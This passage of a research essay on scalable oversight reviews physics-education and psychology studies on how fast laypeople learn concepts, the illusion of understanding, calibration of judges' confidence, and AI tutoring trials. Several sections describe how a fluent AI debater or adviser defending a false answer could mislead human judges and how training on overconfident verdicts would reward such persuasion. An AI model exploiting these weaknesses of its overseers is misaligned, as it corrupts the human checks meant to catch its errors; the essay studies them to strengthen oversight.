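### A whole course

Hake compared 62 introductory mechanics courses taken by 6,542 students in high schools, colleges and universities. In the 14 traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, followed set procedures in the laboratory and sat exams that rewarded standard calculations. The other 48 courses made substantial use of interactive methods, in which students work on a problem or experiment and get immediate feedback by discussing it with classmates or a teacher. The normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved, averaged 0.23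 in the traditional courses and 0.48 in the interactive ones.

A class that started at 40 percent would therefore finish at about 54 percent after a traditional course and 69 percent after an interactive one. Both are below the roughly 80 percent that Hestenes and colleagues treat as the threshold for consistently Newtonian thinking. None of the 62 courses reached a gain of 0.7.

A rough calculation allows a comparison with the Sydney videos. Students who watched the dialogue had a median score of 8.5 out of 26 beforehand and gained 4.77 questions on average, which gives a normalized gain of about

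4.77 / (26 − 8.5) ≈ 0.27.

So 11 minutes of video produced about the same gain as a traditional course. The comparison favors the video, because students took the test right after watching and had just heard the answers to nearly half the questions. The two studies also used different tests. But the comparison still shows that a whole course of lectures can add little to people's understanding of force.

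Hake acknowledges that his sample is biased. He asked for data in talks and on mailing lists, and teachers with good results were more likely to send them. He also did not assign students to methods at random. A sample with many outstanding courses is still useful for his aim, which was to find out whether interactive teaching could do much better than lectures, but it is less suitable for predicting what an average teacher will achieve. All the traditional courses had gains below 0.3, and so did seven of the interactive ones. Hake links many of these seven low gains to problems such as untrained instructors and exams that hardly tested concepts.

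*Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) combined published data from 72 papers, covering about 600 classes and 45,000 students in the United States and Canada. Students in interactive classes again learned significantly more than those in traditional ones, though gains varied widely within each type. Class size, type of institution, average entrance exam scores and scores on the first test did not explain the variation. Teachers may have chosen not to publish poor results here too, so the agreement with Hake does not rule out a shared bias, although the review includes at least one class whose scores fell during the course.

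*Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) compared four interactive teaching methods in 31 courses with 2,855 students. Students learned with all four, but they gained significantly more with SCALE-UP, in which small groups solve problems and do experiments at shared tables, than with Peer Instruction, in which students discuss and vote on questions during a lecture. Video recordings showed that students spent more than 70 percent of the time on their own work in most SCALE-UP classes, compared with less than half in most Peer Instruction classes. Courses were not assigned to methods at random, so the study cannot show that the extra working time caused the extra learning. The result does fit the pattern at Ohio State, where scores rose when students had to produce answers themselves.

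### What students keep

Students at the University of Colorado Boulder forgot almost nothing about force between one physics course and the next. Wilcox, Pollock and Bolton (2020), in *Retention of conceptual learning after an interactive introductory physics course*, gave 1,068 of them the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation at the end of a mechanics course and again at the start of a course on electricity and magnetism. The tests were 1 to 15 months apart, and the students had no mechanics lessons in between. Their average score rose by 0.87 points out of 47, perhaps because they studied for the final exam after the first test. Students with longer gaps did only very slightly worse.

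The evidence about long gaps is limited, because the gap was one or three months for 875 of the students and more than a year for only 63. Students who did not go on to the second course had scored about 6 percent lower on the first test, so the study provides little evidence about weaker students.

Wilcox and colleagues cite similar results for more abstract material. In a comparison of two courses that covered quantum mechanics, one taught through lectures and the other through interactive classes, students in both still remembered almost everything 6 to 18 months later. The evidence on electric circuits is less consistent. One study found a drop of about 25 percent, and a later one found no drop.

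These findings seem to conflict with the rapid losses at Ohio State because the researchers measured different things. Wilcox and colleagues first tested students at the end of the course, so they tracked only knowledge that had lasted the whole term. A student who solved a problem in week four and forgot the idea in week five would already get the question wrong on that first test, so their data would not show that loss.

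Repeated practice probably helps students retain what they learn. Force comes up throughout a mechanics course, in problems about ramps, collisions and orbits, while a particular question about charged plates may come up in only one week's homework. Heckler and Sayre suggest constant practice as one reason some of the gains they observed lasted.

Interactive teaching alone does not prevent forgetting. In *Learning, retention, and forgetting of Newton's third law throughout university physics*, Sayre, Franklin and colleagues (2012) followed students in a course where small groups did experiments and other activities in class. Under Newton's third law, two objects always exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The test asked students to compare the forces that a car and its trailer exert on each other, for example while the car speeds up. Before the lessons on force, scores were around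 the 20 percent expected from guessing, although 80 percent of the students had taken physics before. Scores peaked in week six, at the end of a three-week unit on forces with up to 18 hours of class time. By the end of the term, scores on two of the three harder questions had fallen to just above the guessing rate.

Some months later, students in the course on electricity and magnetism averaged 66 percent on a similar task with electric charges. Sayre and colleagues think the higher average is most likely because weaker students had left. Only about 62 percent of those who started mechanics reached the later course. Even in this group, correct answers fell to 41 percent in the week the class studied electric potential.

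Wilcox and colleagues compared each student's second score with the same student's first, so the loss of weaker students cannot explain the stable scores in Colorado. Although the average score was stable, about 18 percent of students switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right on an average question. This switching supports the warning of Hestenes and colleagues about single questions, and is a problem for any scheme that chooses judges with a short quiz.

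### How far students resemble judges

A judge has an easier task than a student in some respects. The judge may need to understand force only well enough to answer one question about it, rather than dozens. The judge also rules soon after hearing the explanation, so forgetting it within a week matters little unless the same person judges again. If the perfect scores on the day of the homework deadline reflect real understanding, people can understand a concept well for a short time. But those students had just solved a closely related problem, and a judge deciding a new question has no such problem with a known answer to practise on.

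Students also have better teaching than a judge can expect on a new topic. The Sydney researchers based their scripts on decades of studies of students' mistakes about motion, and three physics educators, each with more than 30 years of experience, reviewed the drafts. The gains from the refutation and the dialogue depended on knowing which wrong ideas to discuss. When an AI system explains a concept that people have never studied, nobody will have collected the typical mistakes. The AI system could ask the judge questions to discover them, though a debater defending a false answer would have reason not to correct the mistakes that help its case.

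Most of the students had also chosen to study science or engineering, and universities had selected them. Von Korff and colleagues found that average gains did not depend on a university's entrance exam scores, which suggests that academic selection matters less than teachers often believe. But they compared whole classes. They mention earlier research on individuals at four institutions, and at three of these, students who knew more at the start had a weak tendency to gain more. None of these comparisons includes people who would never sign up for a physics course.

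Judges may be more motivated than students. The students in Sydney received a mark for taking part, regardless of their score, and 57 of them spent less than four minutes on one of the tests. Hake quotes a college teacher who used the same materials with a day class and a night class. The night class had a normalized gain of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for the day class. The night students were about 7 to 10 years older on average, and the teacher found them more mature and dedicated, possibly because they were paying for their own studies. Two small classes are weak evidence, but a well-paid adult judge may well learn faster than a typical first-year student.

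### Concepts without everyday rivals

Newton's laws may be unusually hard to learn because they contradict ideas people have used all their lives. Muller and Sharma argue that a learner with a misconception may need more mental effort than one who knows nothing about the subject. The learner with the misconception has to make sense of the new idea in terms of the old one, and the old one then tends to come back when they try to recall the lesson. People might have no such misconceptions about a concept that an AI system invents.

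The force on a charged particle in a magnetic field comes close to a test of this. Few people have any intuition about it, and it acts in an odd direction, at right angles to both the field and the particle's motion. In Heckler and Sayre's study, correct answers to a question about it rose from 14 percent before the lessons to 63 percent afterwards. Correct answers to the question about force and motion in the mechanics course also started at 14 percent, but stayed there all term.

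But many students confused the magnetic force with the electric force. Before the lessons on magnetism, 57 percent answered that the magnetic force points along the magnetic field, as the electric force does in the electric field they had just studied. After the lessons, many made the reverse mistake. Correct answers about the electric force fell from 65 to 44 percent, while the share of students who placed that force at right angles to the field rose from 11 to 43 percent. These students had quickly learned the new rule but not when it applies. An argument can mislead a judge in the same way by applying a valid new principle where it doesn't hold.

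The question about the magnetic force was also fairly simple, because students could answer it with a memorised rule for the direction. They already knew what forces, charges and directions were. A memorised rule is little use to a judge learning about entropy for the first time. diSessa's example of Ohm's law suggests that everyday intuitions can speed up learning as well as slow it down. A wholly new abstraction may conflict less with those intuitions than Newton's laws do, but still take longer to learn because the learner has less to build on.

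The gains in the following table come from different tests and scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Time spent | Method | Gain | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | Plain video (Muller and colleagues) | 1.8 more correct answers out of 26 | Same questions immediately afterwards |
| 11 minutes | Dialogue video (Muller and colleagues) | 4.8 more correct answers out of 26 | Same questions immediately afterwards |
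| Part of a ten-week course | Traditional teaching and homework on magnetic force (Heckler and Sayre) | From 14 to 63 percent correct | One question, with different students each week |
| A whole course | Traditional teaching (Hake) | Normalized gain of 0.23 | Test of mechanics concepts before and after |
| A whole course | Interactive teaching (Hake) | Normalized gain of 0.48 | Test of mechanics concepts before and after |
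| 1 to 15 months after an interactive course | No further mechanics teaching (Wilcox and colleagues) | 0.9 more correct answers out of 47 | Same test at the end of one course and the start of the next |

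## Why do people feel they understand when they do not?

The students in Sydney gained about as much confidence whichever video they watched, although two of the videos taught them about twice as much as the others. Their own reports of how well they understood (felt understanding) were a poor guide to how well they answered questions (tested understanding). Someone whose felt understanding exceeds their tested understanding has an illusion of understanding.

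A judge who wrongly feels they understand an argument sees no need to ask another question or withhold a verdict. This can happen because people cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they estimate it from clues, such as how easy a text is to read or how much of it they can repeat. These clues often accompany understanding, but a good speaker can also produce them in a listener who has understood very little.

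### Smooth lectures and harder classes

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared how much 149 students in introductory mechanics courses at Harvard University learned with how much they felt they had learned. In the twelfth week of each course, they randomly divided the students between two rooms for two consecutive classes, one on statics (the forces on objects at rest) and one on fluids. For statics, one group had an active class and the other had a lecture. For fluids, the groups swapped methods but kept their instructors. Because every student experienced both methods and both instructors used both, differences in student ability or teaching skill can't easily explain the results.

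Both classes used the same slides and handouts, which contained the key ideas and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor explained the ideas as smoothly as possible and solved the problems while the students filled in the answers. In the active class, the students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around, asking questions and helping. They then heard the same solution as the lecture group.

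At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The researcher who wrote the tests worked only from a list of learning objectives, and the instructors never saw the questions.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after an active class than after a lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures are normally distributed, the average student in an active class scored higher than about 68 percent of the lecture students, but about 71 percent of the lecture students had a stronger feeling of learning than that student. The pattern was similar in the classes on statics and fluids.

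Deslauriers and colleagues describe this as a negative correlation between how much students felt they had learned and how much they had learned. The correlation comes from comparing the two kinds of class, so it does not mean that, within a class, the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least.

Their explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take in information. When a lecture is easy to follow, listeners take this ease as a sign that they are learning. When students struggle with a problem, they take the slowness and frustration as a sign that they are learning badly, even when the struggle is helping them. The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed, and 14 described frustration and confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

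The survey answers fit this explanation. Students who rated their instructor as effective reported 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the teaching method no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, students said they took "effective" to mean mainly clear, organised and smooth. But the influence could also run the other way, with students calling an instructor effective because they felt the class went well.

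An earlier experiment that Deslauriers and colleagues cite gives better evidence that fluency causes the feeling of understanding. Participants watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly, avoided eye contact and lost track of what they were saying. Those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less, but the two groups remembered the same amount.

A debater's delivery could therefore make a judge feel they understand more without teaching them anything. This may put a truthful debater at a disadvantage. Working through a problem about buoyancy would probably teach the judge more than a polished summary, but the judge might feel less sure afterward and might prefer the opponent whose explanation took no effort to follow.

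The researchers also had an instructor warn students, near the start of another active course, that fluency and the feeling of learning can mislead, and explain why in a 20-minute talk. In a survey at the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students said their feelings about the effectiveness of active learning had significantly improved, and 75 percent said the talk had helped them feel more favourable towards it. The survey answers show changes in attitude, and the students may still have been unable to tell which class had taught them more. A whole semester of active classes may also have changed their minds without the talk.

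*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in a survey of other students. In courses with little group activity, 77 percent agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in courses with a lot of it. Because the survey covered whole courses, the Harvard result is probably more than a reaction to one unusual week.

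### A clear video that was wrong

Everyone in the Harvard experiment heard correct physics. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) tested what happens when a clear explanation is false. Their 149 participants were first-semester students training to be primary school teachers at a German university, and 115 of them had taken no physics course in their last three years of school.

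Each student was randomly assigned one of two videos, each a little over two minutes long. Both had the same male narrator, the same visuals and the same example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop. One video correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate, that an object can keep moving without any force, and that the ball stops because of friction. The other taught that a fast, heavy object has a lot of force stored in it, and that the ball stops when this force runs out. This is the same misconception as the belief that a thrown ball carries an upward force that fades.

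The students then rated ten statements about whether the video was correct and easy to follow, whether they now understood force, and whether they needed to learn more about it. They also answered nine questions before and after the video. Each question had two correct options and two that fit the misconception.

| Measure | Misconception video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct ideas, before and after | 48 to 50 percent | 45 to 63 percent |
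| Score for the misconception, before and after | 34 to 65 percent | 33 to 35 percent |
| Belief that they understood, afterwards (1 is the highest, 5 the lowest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Viewers who had learned a physics misconception were about as sure that they understood as viewers who had seen the correct explanation. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconception to make viewers more confident, because it fits everyday experience, but the difference was far from statistically significant. A study of this size could miss a small difference, but both groups were clearly confident.

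The misconception may also have been easier to learn. Scores for the misconception rose 31 points among people who saw it explained, while scores for the correct ideas rose only 18 points among people who saw the correct video. The comparison is rough because the two scores are based on different answers, but it fits the earlier evidence that people learn more slowly when a new idea conflicts with an old one.

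Of the classroom studies, this one most closely resembles the situation of a judge who hears a clear but wrong explanation. The students in Sydney and at Harvard could go wrong only by misunderstanding their teachers, and paying closer attention might have helped them, but the German students who saw the false video went wrong by understanding it as its makers intended. A layperson in consultancy is in the same position when the adviser defends the wrong answer, because the explanation is competent, nobody objects to it, and the judge knows too little to notice the mistake.

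The resemblance has limits. The students had little reason to distrust a video shown in a university study, whereas a judge in consultancy can know that the adviser is wrong half the time. A judge can also ask questions, which the students could not do. Each student saw only one video, so the study does not show how confident people would be after seeing both, as they would in a debate. The test questions stayed close to the videos' content, so they measured recall more than transfer.

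### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can also feel they understand something nobody has explained to them. Most adults use zippers and can openers easily and assume they know how these work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002).

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of individual differences in the illusion, describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. For a zipper, this means explaining how the slider pushes the two rows of teeth together and why they then stay locked. Participants also answered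 a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that people aren't equally overconfident about everything, and that the drop isn't just the effect of doing any writing task. Someone who tries to name a capital city finds out at once whether they know it, whereas someone who can see a zipper's parts and knows what they do can easily feel that they know how the parts work.

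Researchers have since found the illusion in novices, experts and children, though they disagree about its cause. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, question Rozenblit and Keil's interpretation of the differences between kinds of knowledge, and consider how much each kind requires people to relate several parts to one another. Another possible cause is that people misread the question. Someone who hears "How well do you understand how a can opener works?" may think of what it does, and give a high rating that is quite accurate for their understanding of its function. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses this possibility, but also notes that Rozenblit and Keil showed their participants a detailed explanation of how a ballpoint pen works before asking for ratings. That example should have made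 the question fairly clear.

Either cause could lead a judge to sincerely answer yes to "Do you understand why the water level stays the same?" when the judge knows only that it stays the same.

The gap between claimed and actual understanding depends on the topic. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* reports an international survey in which more than 70 percent of participants said they could explain climate change, and a similar share said so of healthy nutrition. At least 63 percent then identified the definition and explanation that scientists accept for nutrition, but only 41 percent did so for climate change. Each question had three options, so a person who guessed would be right about a third of the time. Recognising a correct explanation is also easier than giving one, so even these figures may overstate people's understanding.

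Asking a judge to explain an argument can reveal missing steps, but it is much less likely to reveal false ones. A person who cannot say what holds the teeth of a zipper together notices the gap. But a student who believes in stored force can explain every stage of the golf ball's motion by saying that the club puts force into the ball, the ball uses it up, and the ball stops. This explanation is false but has no gaps, so writing it down might even make the student more confident.

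How well people feel they understand something can also depend on whether they think others understand it. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, an experiment on expert testimony, nearly 300 laypeople read scientific information and rated how well they understood it. Their average rating was 3.11 when they heard that the scientists understood it and 2.70 when they heard that the scientists did not. They also thought they could explain it better when they believed that the scientists could explain it. The effect is modest, but it could matter in scalable oversight, where judges know that the system they are listening to is more capable than they are. In a debate between two equally capable systems, it might raise the judge's confidence in the verdict without favouring either side. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI systems will strengthen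 such illusions, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

### When a judge's confidence is useful

An overseer can work with a judge who often doesn't know which side is right, if the judge says so. The overseer can then discard those verdicts or send the questions to someone else. But if a judge is just as confident when wrong as when right, the overseer can't use that confidence to tell which verdicts to doubt.

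*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, a study of how well readers monitor their comprehension, distinguishes two ways confidence can be accurate. One is calibration, the match between confidence and performance. A well-calibrated judge is right about 70 percent of the time when reporting 70 percent confidence. The other is discrimination, being more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. A judge who reports 60 percent confidence in every verdict and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an overseer choose which verdicts to trust.

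The following table shows two invented judges who each decide 100 debates. Both get 60 of them right.

| Invented judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious judge | 95 percent | 20 | 19 (95 percent) |
| Cautious judge | 50 percent | 80 | 41 (51 percent) |
| Overconfident judge | 95 percent | 80 | 48 (60 percent) |
| Overconfident judge | 50 percent | 20 | 12 (60 percent) |

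Suppose a developer trains an AI system only on the verdicts that a judge gives with 95 percent confidence. The cautious judge supplies 20 verdicts, one of which is wrong. The overconfident judge supplies 80, and 32 of them are wrong. The cautious judge's doubts mean that the developer has to settle the other 80 questions in some other way or leave them open, but the developer knows which questions those are.

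The Brier score summarises the difference between the judges. For each verdict, it takes the square of the difference between the stated confidence *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then averages these squares over all *n* verdicts:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The cautious judge scores about 0.21 and the overconfident judge 0.34. Someone who reported 50 percent confidence in every verdict would score 0.25, so the overconfident judge's statements are worse than no information.

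The overconfident judge's 32 mistakes would do less harm if they were random. But if the judge is more confident when an explanation is fluent, the mistakes will be concentrated among wrong answers with fluent explanations. Training on those verdicts would then reward the system for explaining wrong answers fluently.

Low confidence is safe only if it is accurate. The Harvard students felt they had learned less in the classes that taught them more, so they doubted the wrong classes. A judge who doubts any explanation that takes effort to follow would reject many correct answers on hard subjects and accept easy answers whether or not they were true.

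### When felt understanding does track knowledge

People do judge their knowledge of simple facts and familiar procedures fairly well, as the smaller drops in participants' self-ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's study suggest. A judge who says she has never heard of entropy is probably right.

People can also tell, to some extent, which texts they have understood best. In a typical experiment, participants read several texts, rate their comprehension of each, and then take a test on each. Researchers compare the ratings with the scores by looking at pairs of texts. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower score, the correlation known as gamma is

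*G* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

A value of 0 means the ratings are no better than guessing, and 1 means they always put the texts in the right order. The study of readers' monitoring reports a usual average of 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, the reader puts about 64 percent of these pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

According to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, adults judged their comprehension much more accurately when they first listed keywords for each text, some time after reading it. The correlation rose from 0.27 to about 0.70, which means about 85 percent of the pairs were in the right order. The delay probably helps because readers forget the exact wording and have to rely on what they understood. Judges who state their confidence straight after reading an argument don't have this advantage. Sixth-graders improved only to about 0.40,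 so the benefit may depend on how well people can pick out the main ideas.

Knowing more about a subject may also help people judge their own learning. At Harvard, the link between how much students felt they had learned and their test scores was stronger among those who had scored higher on the Force Concept Inventory before the course. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised crossover trial in which medical students, unlike the Harvard students, felt they had learned more in active classes than in lectures. The paper suggests that these more advanced students may have been better at evaluating their own learning, but that the subject matter could also explain the difference. The medical students' earlier academic performance made no difference to the result, so general ability is an unlikely explanation.

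If prior knowledge is what helps, the objection gives little reason to worry less about concept gaps. A layperson learning about entropy for the first time has little prior knowledge against which to check their feeling of understanding. Expertise in another field may not help much either, since researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts too.

Some apparent overconfidence is a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Some of the lowest scorers on a test were unlucky that day. If they estimate their performance from how they usually do, they will look overconfident even if they are as good as anyone else at judging themselves. This accounts for part of the well-known finding that the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, though researchers dispute how large a part. It cannot explain the results at Harvard or in Germany, because those studies compared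 randomly assigned groups rather than selecting people for low scores.

Even a reader with a gamma of 0.70 could be badly wrong about a false explanation, because comprehension experiments test how well people have understood a text, not whether the text is true. The German students who watched the misconception video had learned much of what it taught. They were right to feel that they could follow its account of the golf ball and apply it to similar questions, but wrong to conclude that they understood force.

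## Do explanations from AI systems teach or only convince?

The lecturers and videos in these experiments gave every student the same explanation. An AI system can instead ask a judge questions, set problems and respond to the judge's mistakes. If this makes learning much faster, the ten minutes that Barnes and colleagues allowed their judges may be enough to learn more than a definition.

### A physics tutor at Harvard

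The best evidence for fast learning comes from an experiment in autumn 2023, in which the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared an AI tutor with ordinary classes in a physics course for life science students. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 students took part in two groups. In one week, the first group went to class while the second worked through a similar lesson at home with the tutor, and the next week they swapped. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, according to The Hechinger Report, and the students took a short test before and after each one.

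The classes were a strong comparison for the tutor because they used active learning, which had outperformed lectures in the experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. Students averaged 3.6 on the test after a class and 4.4 after a session with the tutor. Harvard reports that the gain with the tutor was about twice the gain from a class, which implies an average starting score of roughly 2.8. Students also needed less time with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

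Kestin built the tutor on the technology behind ChatGPT and instructed it to keep its replies to a few sentences, because ChatGPT tends to write long replies, which can overload a student. He also instructed it to reveal only one step of a solution per message and to encourage students to try a step before it revealed the answer. He supplied the correct solutions and the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class, so the tutor did not have to work out the physics itself.

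A judge would rarely have a tutor with such reliable material. The students were also supervised over Zoom, which made them more likely to do the work. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they did not measure how much students remembered later. Kestin told The Hechinger Report that the tutor also showed promise for helping with basic homework problems, but not advanced ones. He thinks AI is best at introducing new material, because that requires little knowledge of the individual student. A layperson judge needs an introduction first, but may need much more to evaluate an argument at the edge of a field.

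Kestin and Miller compared the whole tutor with a class, so their result doesn't show which of the tutor's instructions helped. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a related rule, making learners wait for help, on 334 university students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Some students had only a textbook, some could use an AI tutor after a period of reading alone, and some could use it from the start. In a 25-minute session, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. But students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, so making learners wait for help is not always useful. Reading on one's own differs from attempting a problem and getting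 feedback, however, so the result isn't direct evidence against Kestin and Miller's approach.

Human tutors might not teach much better than AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

### How students used other AI tutors

Google and Fab AI tested an AI tutor with 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that teachers in half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of the Gemini model, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teachers set the goals and wrote starting questions, pairs of students worked with Gemini, and the whole class then discussed what they had learned. Questions that guided students towards a solution made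 up 76.4 percent of Gemini's messages, and direct solutions made up 2.1 percent.

Students in these classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those in the other classrooms, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

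Students with higher starting scores gained more, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of starting score. If that trend is a straight line, students one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and students one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. Laypeople start far behind in the field of the question, so the average effect may overstate how much a layperson judge would gain.

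An AI assistant at the University of Maryland seemed to lower students' grades. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and their 2,379 students. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all the courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations and statistically weaker. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 percent of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 percent.

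Most of the students never used it at all. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of those with access opened the assistant even once, and about 40 percent of these users had just one session. If using it caused the whole drop of 0.29 across all courses, the average user must have lost about

0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations,

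enough to take an average student down to roughly the 3rd percentile. A few questions to a chatbot are very unlikely to do that. Either access affected students in some other way, or much of the difference was due to chance or to differences between instructors. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer, so the experiment says little about AI tutoring of the kind that Kestin designed.

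Students used AI far more in a middle school study that Liu released in the same month. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that about half of 6,000 students used an AI tutor to solve at least two problems a week that their teachers had chosen. Those who did had higher test scores, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

Randomised experiments also suggest that guidance matters. Gallegos advised university students on using a course chatbot as a tutor before their final exam. The advice raised their exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and their opinion of the chatbot's usefulness by 0.38. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations. Students could not get help from AI on the assessments, which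 were typically supervised exams on paper, so the gain was in what they could do by themselves.

Students may like using AI in a class without learning more from it. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, a blog post by rojasc, reports a semester-long experiment in which students with AI were more confident and rated the course more highly but got no better grades. They also spent less time on the course outside class, so they had some reason to be satisfied.

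### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Unlike students in a tutoring trial, who have a test ahead of them, people who ask a chatbot a question often read its explanation only to decide whether to believe the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from academic fields, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

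The participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50 percent. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59 to 60 percent. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 75 to 78 percent, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

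In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers came with no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

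When participants had to answer the academic questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Participants lacked the knowledge to correct the AI, and the explanations did not supply it. The models are now very old, and current ones would answer most of these questions correctly. But a judge in scalable oversight faces questions at the limit of what a current model can do, where wrong answers are more likely.

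One of the physics questions also shows how a person can get the right answer from an explanation and learn something false. A moving cart of 1.5 kilograms hits a stationary cart of 0.5 kilograms and sticks to it. Which quantity do the carts then share? The answer is velocity, because carts that are stuck together must move together. One short explanation from GPT-3.5 gave this answer but claimed that velocity "is conserved in collisions". What a collision conserves is momentum, mass times velocity. If the first cart was moving at 4 metres per second, the total momentum is 1.5 × 4 = 6 units both before and after, so the joined carts move at

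6 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 3 metres per second.

The first cart slowed from 4 to 3, so its velocity changed. A judge who accepted this explanation would give a correct verdict but probably get the next question about collisions wrong. Steyvers and colleagues did not test what participants had learned about the subject matter, so their study cannot show how often this happened.

### Reading court judgments with AI

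In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both how well people felt they understood a difficult text and how well they answered questions about it. The system of the same name uses AI to turn a court judgment into summaries, timelines and diagrams linked to the original passages. Sixteen people with no legal training read one theft judgment of about 14 pages as an ordinary PDF and another with JudgmentLens. They answered five questions about each.

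| Average result | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Reported workload (out of 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Reported understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Comprehension score (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The rise in reported understanding was statistically significant, but the rise in the comprehension score was not. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the score runs from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 2.24.

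The sample is too small to show that this was an illusion of understanding. The readers' comprehension score rose by 1.06 of a possible 2.25 points (47 percent), and their reported understanding rose by 1.50 of a possible 3.05 points (49 percent). The scales are not directly comparable, but on this rough calculation the two rose by about the same proportion. The readers also finished sooner. A larger study might find that JudgmentLens improves comprehension.

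The experiment's design also favored the AI. Chen and colleagues had checked the system's facts and links by hand, so readers did not have to spot false explanations. Readers could consult the judgment while answering, so the questions tested whether they could find and interpret information more than whether they had learned any law.

Afterwards, the same participants read a third judgment with the help of the chatbot DeepSeek. One said they had not known what to ask because it was unclear which points were important. Another found that checking the chatbot's answers replaced analysing the case. A judge who questions an AI adviser about an unfamiliar concept may also not know what to ask, since people need some grasp of a subject to ask the question that would expose a mistake.

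### Persuasion by volume

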